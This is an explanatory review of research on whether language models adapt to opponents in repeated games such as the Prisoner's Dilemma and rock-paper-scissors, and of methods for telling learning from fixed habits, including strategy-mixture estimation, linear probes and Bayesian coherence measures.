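Choices can fall each round even if players don't reason more deeply or revise their view of the others. If everyone starts at 50 and then always chooses two thirds of the previous average, the choices are 33, 22, 15, 10 and 7. The models' prompts even listed two thirds of the previous average. Measured against the previous average, the models' depth of reasoning changed little and stayed below one and a half steps.

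*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that some models track their position in a game. The study covers 25 models and 38 games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the models are told there will be ten rounds. In the ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time in the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 began at nearly 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3% throughout. In the human experiments that Affonso cites, cooperation typically ends up between 10% and 20%.

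Gemini's drop to zero shows that not all language models ignore which round they are in. But it isn't evidence of adapting to an opponent, because a player can decide before round 1 to defect in round 10. The gradual decline before the drop might be such evidence. The models played against one another as well as against fixed programs, so a cooperative model met many defectors, and reacting to them would lower its curve. Separate curves for each opponent would show how much of the decline was a reaction.

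### Habits that look like learning

A player's moves can also depend on past rounds even if the player learns nothing about the opponent. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* repeats a human rock-paper-scissors experiment with six models from 2024 and early 2025, in games of 50 rounds. For 36 of 90 people (40%) and 63 of 126 model runs (50%), the next move depended significantly on whether the player had just won, lost or tied. Chance could explain this difference, especially since the runs came from only six models.

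People and models differed more in their habits. People's habits varied, while many models downgraded after more than 60% of their losses, switching to the move that their last move beats. Both groups then played against two bots that followed a rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss and moved at random after a tie. The table shows average wins minus losses.

| The bot's usual rule | People | Models |
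|---|---|---|
| Repeats after winning, upgrades after losing | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| Downgrades after winning, repeats after losing | +6.4 | -6.4 |

The models' apparent learning advantage over people in the first row could come from a habit of downgrading after a loss, which happens to be the right reply to that bot. If a model plays paper and loses to scissors, the bot repeats scissors and the model wins by downgrading to rock. The second bot would instead downgrade from scissors to paper, which beats the model's rock. The same thing happens in the next round, so a model with this habit keeps losing until the bot breaks its rule.

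The models hardly changed this habit between the two bots, but people repeated winning moves over 20 percentage points more often against the second bot. This was the right adjustment because that bot repeats its losing moves. DeepSeek-R1 did worst against it, with about 20 more losses than wins per game. Newer models may not be this rigid. Three of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested in late 2025 beat a range of bots that no single habit could have beaten.

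Other researchers have let agents carry lessons from one game to the next, for example as written notes. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared four such "self-evolving" agents with 32 people on Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, and a puzzle in which the player builds walls to trap a cat. Each person played one of the games at least 11 times, and each agent played 128 episodes. The researchers scored moves as well as results to see whether players stopped making tempting but shortsighted moves, such as flipping as many discs as possible in Othello.

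All 12 people who played Four in a Row chose the best move more often by the end, and 10 of the 11 Othello players made better decisions in critical positions. The agents' play changed too, but improvements were erratic and often disappeared in later games. They wrote down sound principles, such as keeping many moves available, but failed to apply them. Sometimes they miscalculated where a piece would land. So storing experience doesn't guarantee lasting improvement, even over far more games than people needed to improve.

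However, this tests how well an agent learns a game, and only indirectly how well it learns about an opponent. Guo and colleagues present the cat puzzle as a test of spatial planning, and their board-game scores reward moves that are strong against any opponent. An agent could do badly on these measures and still notice that a particular rival always makes the same mistake.

### Game, model or prompt

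Averages from other studies don't settle the disagreement. Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026, though its own table shows that two of them had no human players. It finds that models consistently tend to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. These tendencies can conflict, since a more cooperative player in a Prisoner's Dilemma is further from equilibrium. The size of a difference could rarely be extracted from the abstracts. The review's one clear estimate for cooperation is that GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37% for people.

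Teo proposes testing whether a player's last choice in a repeated game helps predict the next one after accounting for the state of the game, and expects that it will for people but not for models. A player with a rigid habit would also pass this test, so it can detect dependence on the past but not adaptation.

The type of game explains much of the apparent conflict between falling guesses and steady contributions. A player who applies a fixed rule to the last round's average can produce either pattern. Guessing two thirds of the last average moves guesses towards zero, while contributing 5 tokens plus half the last average keeps a group at 10. The guessing-game results are therefore consistent with Teo's idea of a static player, but the steady contributions don't prove it.

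Model ability seems to matter more for the last round, but more capable models don't always defect. Teo suggests that models larger than those in the Qwen study may defect in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro fits this, but Claude Opus 4.6, also far more capable than Qwen 2.5, usually kept cooperating. Affonso found that the company behind a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Between generations of OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while for Google it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. A model that doesn't defect at the end may be unable to work out that defection pays, or it may be able to but still favour cooperation because of its training. Affonso can't rule out either explanation for Claude.

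The prompts also differed in ways that could affect learning. The guessing-game prompt encouraged players to use the history to improve, the auction prompt warned against looking for patterns, and the Qwen prompt required an answer with only a number. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, wording alone had a large effect. Models cooperated 16% of the time when the prompt described a single round, and 33% when it described the same game as one that would continue after each round with probability zero. People cooperated about 10% of the time in both cases. Nearly all of the models' increase came from Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7.

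When the chance of another round rose from one half to three quarters, people's cooperation increased from 27% to 38%, while the models' stayed at about 38%. Like the 32B Qwen model, these models seem to have reacted more to the mention of an open-ended game than to its expected length.

These experiments varied the game, the model and the prompt together, so we can't tell how much each affected the results. Researchers could separate the effect of the prompt from that of the opponents by showing current models the record of a human group whose contributions fell, asking once for only a number and once letting the models reason first. If the models contributed less in both versions, playing against copies of themselves would be the likelier reason contributions stayed flat. If they contributed less only when they could reason first, the reply format would be the likelier reason.

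## Telling updating from habit in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

A player who always uses tit-for-tat responds to each of the opponent's moves but learns nothing about the opponent. The player responds to a defection the same way in round 90 as in round 2, however often the opponent has defected. An updating player's response to the same recent moves depends on what it learned about the opponent in earlier rounds. A language model that reacts to past moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore be following a habit, so researchers need ways to distinguish habit from updating.

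### Cooperation after each outcome

The simplest method is to measure how often a player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The table shows these rates for five well-known strategies. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1.

| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the opponent defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
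|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GRIM | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always defect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A player who follows one of these rules has the same four rates against every opponent, whereas a learner's rates differ between opponents. For example, after mutual cooperation a learner keeps cooperating with tit-for-tat but defects against an opponent it has recognised as an unconditional cooperator. Comparing the first and second halves of a single game is a weaker test, because a player who planned from the start to defect near the end would also show a change.

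### Estimating a mixture of strategies

Average defection rates can be misleading when a model plays differently from game to game, because the average may not describe any of the games. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, play 250 games of up to 50 rounds. With the same prompt, and against opponents that never defected, the model defected in more than 60% of rounds in some games and almost never in others.

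In 2011 the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced a method that estimates how common each strategy is in a group. It assumes that each player follows one strategy from a list, apart from random errors at rate γ. If player i's choices match strategy k in m of T rounds, their probability under that strategy is

Pᵢₖ = (1 - γ)ᵐ γ^(T - m).

A computer then searches for the error rate and the strategy shares πₖ that maximise

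Σᵢ ln( Σₖ πₖ Pᵢₖ ).

Suppose the opponent defects only in round 3 of a ten-round game, and the player defects only in round 4. Tit-for-tat matches all ten of the player's choices, unconditional cooperation nine and GRIM four. With an error rate of 5%, the choices have a probability of 60% under tit-for-tat, 3% under unconditional cooperation and about one in 80 million under GRIM. If nobody had defected, the probability would have been 60% under all three, and we could not have distinguished between them.

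Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, applied the method to people and to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, playing the same game. Of their 234 participants, 180 played against GPT-5.2 and 54 against each other. Each person played seven games that continued after each round with probability 0.8. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they cooperated and 17 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator got nothing. The table shows the estimated shares when people played GPT-5.2, either without communication or after one chat at the start of each game.

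| Strategy | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | People, no chat | People, one chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0% | 0% | 40% | 2% |
| Always cooperate | 0% | 5% | 6% | 14% |
| Tit-for-tat | 90% | 47% | 9% | 8% |
| GRIM | 8% | 43% | 40% | 56% |
| Others | 2% | 5% | 5% | 20% |

The clearest difference between people and GPT-5.2 was in their priors, because it appeared before they had seen any of their opponent's moves. Without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of 98% to 100% of games, while people did so in 50% to 65%.

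GPT-5.2's estimated GRIM share rose from 8% without chat to 43% with it. Anwar and Georgalos think the estimate rose because people behaved differently, not because the model became less forgiving. Only rounds after a defection can distinguish tit-for-tat from GRIM or unconditional cooperation, and these made up 47% of rounds without chat but 16% with it. The games also lasted only about four rounds on average, and GPT-5.2 kept no memory between games, so even a good learner would have had little chance to show that it could adapt.

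The method can also hide learning, because every strategy on the list is fixed. In an example game from *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, a small reasoning model cooperated with an unconditional cooperator for seven rounds, then defected for the other 23. Win-stay, lose-shift matches 29 of the 30 choices, since it repeats a defection that has just earned 5 points. The estimate would treat the first defection, the move that suggests learning, as a random error. Playing the same model against a constant defector would help distinguish the two, because win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation after every mutual defection and a learner doesn't.

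### Ten rounds against scripted opponents

Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four other models from 2022 and 2023 against simple programs in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator got nothing. The last column of the table shows the score that constant defection would have earned, the highest possible against these three programs.

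| Opponent | GPT-4's defections | GPT-4's points | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Always defects | 9 | 45 | 50 |
| Defects once, then cooperates | 9 | 90 | 95 |

GPT-4 made the same choices that GRIM would have made. Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as unforgiving because it never cooperated again with the program that defected only in the first round. But GPT-4 earned more by defecting than the 72 points it would have earned by forgiving that program. A player that had learned to exploit cooperation would also have exploited the program that always cooperated, which GPT-4 didn't do.

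Exploiting a cooperator doesn't prove learning either. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, defected against the unconditional cooperator in nine rounds out of ten and earned 98 points. It also defected in 80% or 90% of rounds against every other opponent, so it was probably defecting out of habit.

GPT-4 did respond to descriptions of the opponent. When the researchers told it the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round. In an earlier version of the paper, Akata and colleagues report that when they told it the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3. An agent simply playing GRIM out of habit would ignore this information. But GPT-4 didn't change its play in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance of another round.

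The history had some effect on GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes, the coordination game in which it predicted an alternating opponent but kept choosing its own favourite. When a program always chose GPT-4's less preferred option, GPT-4 gave in and chose it too in 60% of rounds. It never gave in to the alternating program, whichever labels or payoffs the researchers used. Asking GPT-4 for a prediction before it chose raised the share of rounds in which the players matched from 50% to 80%.

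The researchers then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. In the Battle of the Sexes, people matched GPT-4's choice more often and earned more when it predicted first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores didn't change significantly. People can adapt too, so these results don't show how much of the better coordination came from GPT-4.

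### A hundred rounds against random opponents

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) gave three models much more time to learn. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each played 100 games of 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and did so again for each of a range of probabilities. The prompt set the goal of earning as many points as possible in the long run, and the researchers checked that the models could answer questions about the rules and the history.

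A random opponent never retaliates, so the best response is to defect in every round, however often the opponent cooperates. The table compares Llama 3's play with the play that two fixed habits would produce.

| Opponent cooperates | Tit-for-tat cooperates | GRIM cooperates | Llama 3 cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 2% | under 30% |
| 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | under 30% |
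| Always | 100% | 100% | nearly 100% |

Llama 3 defected against nearly every opponent, which looks strategic, but it cooperated with the one opponent that was completely safe to exploit, as GRIM would. The mixture method also classified it as GRIM at every level of hostility.

Llama 2 hardly cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40% of the time, but cooperated much more once the opponent's rate passed about 60% to 70%. A player who responds only to the opponent's last move would produce a straight line instead of this S-shaped curve, so Llama 2 must have used more information. For both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the best-fitting strategy changed from GRIM to unconditional cooperation as opponents became friendlier, which would not happen if the models followed a single fixed strategy. The models may have been estimating how cooperative the opponent was, but if so, they used the estimate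 to reciprocate rather than to earn more points.

Llama 2 did not benefit from seeing a longer history of play. Against a constant defector, it switched to defection within about five to ten rounds. When the prompt contained the whole history, it later drifted back towards cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues therefore used ten-round histories in their main experiments. The model's GRIM-like play in those experiments can't be true GRIM, because a defection disappears from the prompt after ten rounds. The loss of an already learned response resembles GPT OSS 120B's declining win rate in rock-paper-scissors. A rule based only on the previous round can't explain why this loss would depend on the length of the history.

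### Tournaments and strategy classifiers

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments between language models and ten classical strategies. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Strategies that scored well in one of the five phases got more copies in the next. The language models nearly always survived. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when they did much worse as a result. Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation.

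Survival is weak evidence of learning, since a fixed rule like tit-for-tat can also survive in such tournaments. Matches were also short, averaging only about nine rounds in the longest version. Better evidence comes from the nearly 32,000 explanations the models gave for their moves. In many of them, the models discuss what strategy the opponent might be using.

One of these explanations shows how a model can use the history and still misread its opponent. Gemini was playing against generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a tenth of defections. In the first three moves, the opponent cooperated once and defected twice. Gemini reasoned from this count that the opponent would probably defect again, so it defected too. It didn't consider what had caused the opponent's defections. Generous tit-for-tat defects only after the other player does, so both must have been responses to Gemini's own defections.

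One of the classical players uses Bayes' rule to decide whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, GRIM, unconditional cooperation or unconditional defection, then best-responds to the most likely one. Researchers could use this player as a benchmark for the language models by giving both the same histories and counting how often they choose the same move, especially when tit-for-tat would choose differently.

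Other researchers identify strategies with a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) trained a recurrent neural network on simulated players who used unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift. The network identified about 94% of them correctly even when the players made errors in 5% of rounds. The paper then applied the network to ten-round games between language models.

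In the paper's results, win-stay, lose-shift was the most common strategy for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often cooperated unconditionally (31.7%). Mistral Large was spread fairly evenly over all four strategies. The paper's conclusion contradicts these results by describing Llama as often defecting unconditionally.

The classifier's accuracy applies only to players who use one of the four strategies. It has no category for a learner, or even for GRIM, so it either mislabels such players or leaves them out as uncertain. Huynh and colleagues also count a game towards every strategy that fits it. A model that cooperated with a cooperative partner in every round of every game would therefore appear to use unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift a third of the time each. An even spread like Mistral's may partly reflect games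 in which too little happened to tell the strategies apart. The researchers acknowledge that ten rounds may be too few to identify settled strategies.

### Comparisons with human play

Fontana and colleagues compare their models with people in earlier experiments by Dal Bó and Fréchette and others, and conclude that the models were at least as cooperative. In those experiments, 70% to 90% of strategies resembled unconditional defection when the game was likely to end soon and defection was tempting. Tit-for-tat became more common when games lasted longer and cooperation paid better. But the people played other people, who could retaliate, while the models played programs that chose their moves at random. Anwar and Georgalos offer a closer comparison because people and GPT-5.2 played the same game, though the people and the model had different kinds of partners.

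A closer match in average cooperation wouldn't show that a model learns as people do. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation*, used language models to repeat an experiment in which more than 500 people played games with 121 different payoff matrices, including versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. People cooperated 48% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 40%, Qwen 2.5 7B 57% and Mistral 7B 72%. Qwen's average was nearly as close to the human one as Llama's, but across matrices Qwen stayed close to the Nash equilibrium, while Llama came closest to the human pattern.

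Each game had only one round, so the models had no history to learn from and the study measured their priors. The results also depended on the method. When the researchers asked Llama only for a choice, its cooperation looked almost random across the games. The human-like pattern appeared after they guided it through the reasoning and used a second model to filter out illogical answers.

### An opponent that changes after round 50

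A better test of updating uses an opponent that changes strategy halfway through a long game. Suppose it plays tit-for-tat for the first 50 of 100 rounds, but makes the wrong move 10% of the time. From round 51 it tries to defect every round, with the same error rate.

A Bayesian observer who knows both rules can calculate the probability that the opponent has switched from the old rule to the new one. Suppose the observer is sure after round 50 that no switch has happened, and expects one with a probability of 1% in each round. As long as the agent keeps cooperating, each defection is nine times as likely under the new rule as under the old one. The first defection therefore raises the odds of a switch from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8%. The observer then allows for a 1% chance of a switch before the next round and repeats the calculation. The table also gives results for other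 error rates.

| Defections in a row | 1% errors | 10% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | 99% | 48% | 7% |
| 3 | over 99% | 89% | 17% |
| 4 | over 99% | 99% | 34% |
| 5 | over 99% | over 99% | 55% |

With a 10% error rate, the observer needs three defections to be fairly confident that the opponent has changed, and four to be nearly certain. A tit-for-tat player reacts after just one, so a fast response is not a sign of learning, and a model that waits a few rounds may be the better learner.

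The isolated errors in the first 50 rounds are more revealing. A tit-for-tat player retaliates against each one, but a learner who has noticed that the opponent returns to cooperation should become more tolerant. A fixed rule such as "defect after three defections in a row" would also ignore single errors, so researchers should vary the error rate. A learner should wait longer before changing its play when the opponent has made more errors, while a player with a fixed rule will not wait any longer.

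Retaliation also makes the change harder to detect. If the agent answers the first defection by defecting, tit-for-tat and a constant defector will both probably defect in the following round, so that move no longer helps distinguish them. To find out which opponent it faces, the agent has to cooperate again, which earns it 0 points instead of 1 if the opponent has changed.

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, ran a test of this kind with ten people and unnamed language models. They report that the best model took 3.7 rounds on average to recover after the opponent changed, compared with 5.4 for people. But they write in their introduction that models adapted more slowly than people.

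These results have other problems. Singh and colleagues treat a return towards earlier levels of cooperation as recovery, but against an opponent that has started to defect, the right response is to stop cooperating. They also report that the model averaged 4.25 points against opponents with a fixed strategy while cooperating 81.4% of the time. Both figures can't be right, because under their payoffs a player earns at most 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting, which limits the average at that rate of cooperation to 3.37 points a round. The study therefore can't establish who adapts faster.

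### New labels and payoffs

Renaming the moves tests whether a model responds to the history or to particular words. In Akata and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 remained unforgiving under all but two combinations of letters and units, both with payoffs in coins. A simple preference for a letter is therefore unlikely to explain this behaviour. But a model that learned a script for the Prisoner's Dilemma in training could recognise the game from its payoffs and apply the same script under any labels.

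Changing the payoffs tests for such a script. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 points and mutual defection 0, while a lone cooperator earns 1 and a lone defector 2. Cooperation then earns one point more than defection whatever the opponent does, so a player who takes the payoffs into account would cooperate throughout. Against an opponent that cooperates at random half the time, a tit-for-tat player would still defect in about half the rounds, earning on average half a point less per round than a player who always cooperates.

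Multiplying all payoffs by the same number is a different check, because it leaves the best response unchanged. Huynh and colleagues multiplied them by 0.1 and 10. GPT-4o defected more when payoffs were small, while Mistral Large defected more when they were large. These changes can't come from anything the models had learned about their opponents. However, the paper is unclear about whether the numbers were rewards or penalties, and that determines which option counts as defection.

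Newer models need these checks too. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) varies how the prompt presents the game to DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model plays ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a random player, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector, with 30 runs per condition. Researchers could compare how often a model cooperates after the same outcome across these opponents, but ten rounds are too few for a midgame change like the one above.

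### Declining to exploit a cooperator

An unconditional cooperator may be the simplest opponent for separating learning from a tit-for-tat habit, since a learner could discover that defection always scores higher, while tit-for-tat would never try it. But a model that keeps cooperating may have understood the opponent and chosen not to take advantage of it. Developers train models to be helpful and considerate, and Affonso found that the company behind a model predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning ability did. Counting all continued cooperation as a failure to learn would penalise models for the values their developers intended.

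Caution can also explain why GPT-5.2 rarely defected first in Anwar and Georgalos's game. Suppose it had defected once to test a partner, cooperated in the next round, and then exploited the partner only if they hadn't retaliated. On average, it would have lost 17 points against tit-for-tat and gained 29 against an unconditional cooperator. The test is worth making only if there is more than a 37% chance that the partner is an unconditional cooperator rather than a tit-for-tat player. An estimated 6% of people were unconditional cooperators without chat and 14% after one chat, so a purely selfish player with good information about people would also have rarely defected first.

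Policy regret, which takes the opponent's reactions into account, measures how much a model lost by cooperating but not why it cooperated. Researchers could separate the reasons by running the game twice and telling the model the opponent's rule in only one run. If the model exploits a cooperative opponent only when told the rule, its values didn't prevent exploitation, so it must have cooperated in the other run because it failed to learn the rule or was reluctant to risk testing the opponent. If it cooperates even when told the rule, the reason is more likely to be its values or a fixed habit. Instructing the model to maximise its own score would make the comparison clearer, though training might still override that instruction.

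Akata and colleagues' results come close to such a comparison. GPT-4 never exploited the unconditional cooperator, but it defected throughout when told that an opponent would defect once and then cooperate. So it does not always avoid exploiting cooperation. It may still have defected because of the opponent's one defection, and the researchers would need to describe a fully cooperative opponent to rule this out.

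Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a game in which learning benefits both players. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4's failure to follow the alternation lowered its own score by an average of 3.5 points a round and its opponent's by 5. Concern for the opponent can't explain this failure, because it hurt the opponent more than it hurt GPT-4.

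## Measuring what agents believe about their opponents

When an agent plays badly, its choices don't show whether it failed to learn about its opponent or learned but failed to act on what it learned. A game that people played in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2002) illustrates the problem. The matrix shows the row player's points.

| | Green | Red |
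|---|---|---|
| **Green** | 6 | 3 |
| **Red** | 3 | 5 |

If the opponent chooses green with probability p, green earns the agent 3 + 3p on average and red earns 5 - 2p, so green is better whenever p is above 40%. If the agent chooses red after the opponent has chosen green in most rounds, the agent may have misread the record, or it may expect green and choose red out of habit. Even if the agent correctly chooses green, we learn little more about its belief, because it could put p anywhere between 40% and 100%.

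Fitting a learning model to the choices doesn't solve this. Nyarko and Schotter also asked people what they expected, so they could estimate the weight each player gave to old rounds (the φ of weighted fictitious play) from either stated beliefs or choices. The estimates from stated beliefs clustered around 1, meaning almost no forgetting, while those from choices centred on 0, as if only the last round counted.

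### Three ways to measure a belief

The simplest way to measure what a model believes about its opponent is to ask it. Sobotka and colleagues add a question to the end of the game prompt, such as how likely the opponent is to choose each move, and send this as a separate query so the answer can't influence the game. But the question may prompt the model to work out something it would not have worked out while choosing a move.

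Researchers with access to a model's internals can use a linear probe instead. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small statistical model that predicts a fact about the game from this list. For a hidden state h, its predicted probabilities are

softmax(Wh + b),

where W and b are the values that the probe learns, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. Sobotka and colleagues generated 4,000 games against opponents with known probabilities and recorded the hidden state just before the model gave its move. They trained the probe on 65% of the games, chose its settings on 15% and tested it on the rest. The language model itself stayed unchanged.

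The third method suits models that reason in writing. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* cuts the reasoning off after each sentence, makes the model answer a multiple-choice question about the opponent's strategy, and records the probability of each answer. It then does the same for the model's intended move. This produces one curve for the belief and one for the move in every round. The method still relies on asking the model, but it can detect a belief that the model later abandons.

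### Stated beliefs and decoded beliefs

Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, the first two in quantised versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. The models had to answer with only a move. In four of the five tests, the beliefs that probes decoded were more accurate than the ones the models stated. These tests covered an opponent's probabilities in a repeated game, the equilibrium of a game, and an opponent's card in a simple form of poker. The exception was guessing a secret word in a party game, where the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe.

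The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 2,600 games with the right answers and could learn, for example, that the researchers drew each opponent's probability of choosing A uniformly between 0 and 1. Given that distribution, the best estimate of the probability after k choices of A in n rounds is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If an opponent has chosen A in both of two rounds, the best estimate is therefore 75%, while a simple count gives 100%. The models sometimes answered with fractions such as 4/6, which suggests that they were reporting counts. Part of the gap may therefore come from the probe's training and not from knowledge that the models failed to express.

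A probe might also do the inference itself. To check this, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor on the raw history instead of the hidden states. It estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did, so the probe may have been doing much of the counting in that test. Another test described two possible types of opponent in the prompt and asked which one was right. The predictor stayed near chance while the probe did much better, so the model must have combined the history with the descriptions.

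For the larger models, probes identified the type correctly more than 75% of the time when each type had one set of probabilities, but less than 65% of the time when each type used different probabilities in red and blue rounds. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before stating a belief, did better in the coloured version, so the colours are not a problem for every model.

Sobotka and colleagues also looked at how Llama's hidden state stores the history. They trained probes on the hidden state in round 15 to recover the opponent's move from each earlier round, and measured how much training each probe needed to reach 80% accuracy. The first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover, and those in the middle were the hardest. People's memory for lists shows the same pattern, which psychologists call primacy and recency effects. The researchers warn that an opponent could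 exploit this by cooperating at the beginning and end of a negotiation and cheating in between.

That warning assumes that moves which are easy to decode also influence the model's choices more, which the experiment didn't test. Researchers could test this by swapping the opponent's moves in rounds 1 and 8 when they differ. The total for each move would stay the same, so an agent that knows its opponent plays with fixed probabilities should choose as before. Researchers would also need histories longer than 15 rounds, which is short compared with the 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

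### How far a belief should move

To find out whether beliefs change by the right amount, Sobotka and colleagues adapt a measure from Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* It is called the Bayesian coherence coefficient, or BCC. Suppose an opponent belongs to type 1 or type 2, and the model gives them probabilities b(1) and b(2). The model's observed update in round t is the change in its log odds:

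Δₜ = ln[bₜ(1) / bₜ(2)] - ln[bₜ₋₁(1) / bₜ₋₁(2)].

If the types choose move a with probabilities π₁(a) and π₂(a), Bayes' rule requires an update of

Λₜ = ln[π₁(aₜ) / π₂(aₜ)].

The BCC for round t is the correlation between Δₜ and Λₜ across many games.

Suppose a type 1 opponent chooses A with probability 0.8 and a type 2 opponent chooses A with probability 0.3. Otherwise, each chooses B. The log odds that the opponent is type 1 should rise by ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98 after an A and change by ln(0.2/0.7) = -1.25 after a B. An agent that starts with a 50% belief that the opponent is type 1 should move to 73% after an A, then to 43% if the next move is a B.

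The table shows invented updates by two models in the same round of four games. It includes the slope of the line that best predicts the observed updates from the Bayesian ones.

| Opponent's move | Bayesian update | Cautious model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| A | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| B | -1.25 | -0.63 | -0.10 |
| B | -1.25 | -0.63 | -0.90 |
| **BCC** | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
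| **Slope** | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The cautious model always updates its beliefs half as far as it should, but its BCC is still perfect because correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the updates. Researchers therefore need the slope as well. Neither number measures accuracy, since a model that starts out almost certain of the wrong opponent type can score 1 on both and still be wrong for many rounds.

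The slope for Llama's decoded beliefs about the opponent's type was close to 1 in the early rounds but later fell well below 1. The BCC of the three models' decoded beliefs also fell, to less than half its initial value by round 10. The BCC of their stated beliefs started lower and also declined. Stated beliefs showed the same decline in BCC for GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though it was slower for GPT-5 and Claude.

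The slope may shrink because the models respond less to new evidence as the history grows, but it could also shrink because of a ceiling in the measurement. After eight As and two Bs, the Bayesian probability of type 1 is already 99.5%, and after sixteen As and four Bs it is 99.998%. If a probe never gives a probability above 99%, its log odds can't exceed 4.6, so its updates have to shrink. Researchers could rule this out by including only rounds in which the Bayesian probability is still between 10% and 90%.

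Imran and colleagues' results make a ceiling less likely as the whole explanation. They tested how language models without instruction tuning revised their expectations after a single new statement. For example, a speaker mentioned a taste in books, and the researchers measured how the model's expectations about the speaker's favourite novelist changed. All the models updated too little. The listed slopes range from 0.30 to 0.48, and in most model families the larger model's slope was closer to 1. But these models had at most about 15 billion parameters, and the researchers suspect that the unusual statements in their tests contributed to the low slopes.

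Cautious updating may do little harm against an opponent that never changes. After eight As and two Bs, an agent that always moved half as far as Bayes' rule requires would give type 1 a probability of 94% instead of 99.5%, and would nearly always choose the same move as it would at 99.5%. Cautious updating would do more harm if the opponent changed its strategy late in the game, when the models' updates were smallest.

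### What the decoded belief was worth

Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what each model would have earned by playing the best response to its decoded belief. Each of the three models would have earned more this way in about 95% of games. That figure overstates the problem, because a model that gives even 1% probability to the worse move counts as falling short. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used only each model's most probable move, but the size of the loss is more informative than how often it occurs.

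Llama's own play covered 34.4% of the distance between random play and the best possible play. Acting on its decoded belief would have covered 96.2% of the remaining distance, bringing the total to 97.5%. The points in the table follow from these percentages and from the games' payoffs, which the researchers drew uniformly between 0 and 10.

| Player | Points per round | Share of the possible gain over random play |
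|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 5.00 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.46 | 34% |
| Ignores the history and assumes the opponent chooses evenly | 6.17 | 87% |
| Best response to Llama's decoded belief | 6.31 | 97.5% |
| Knows the opponent's true probabilities | 6.35 | 100% |

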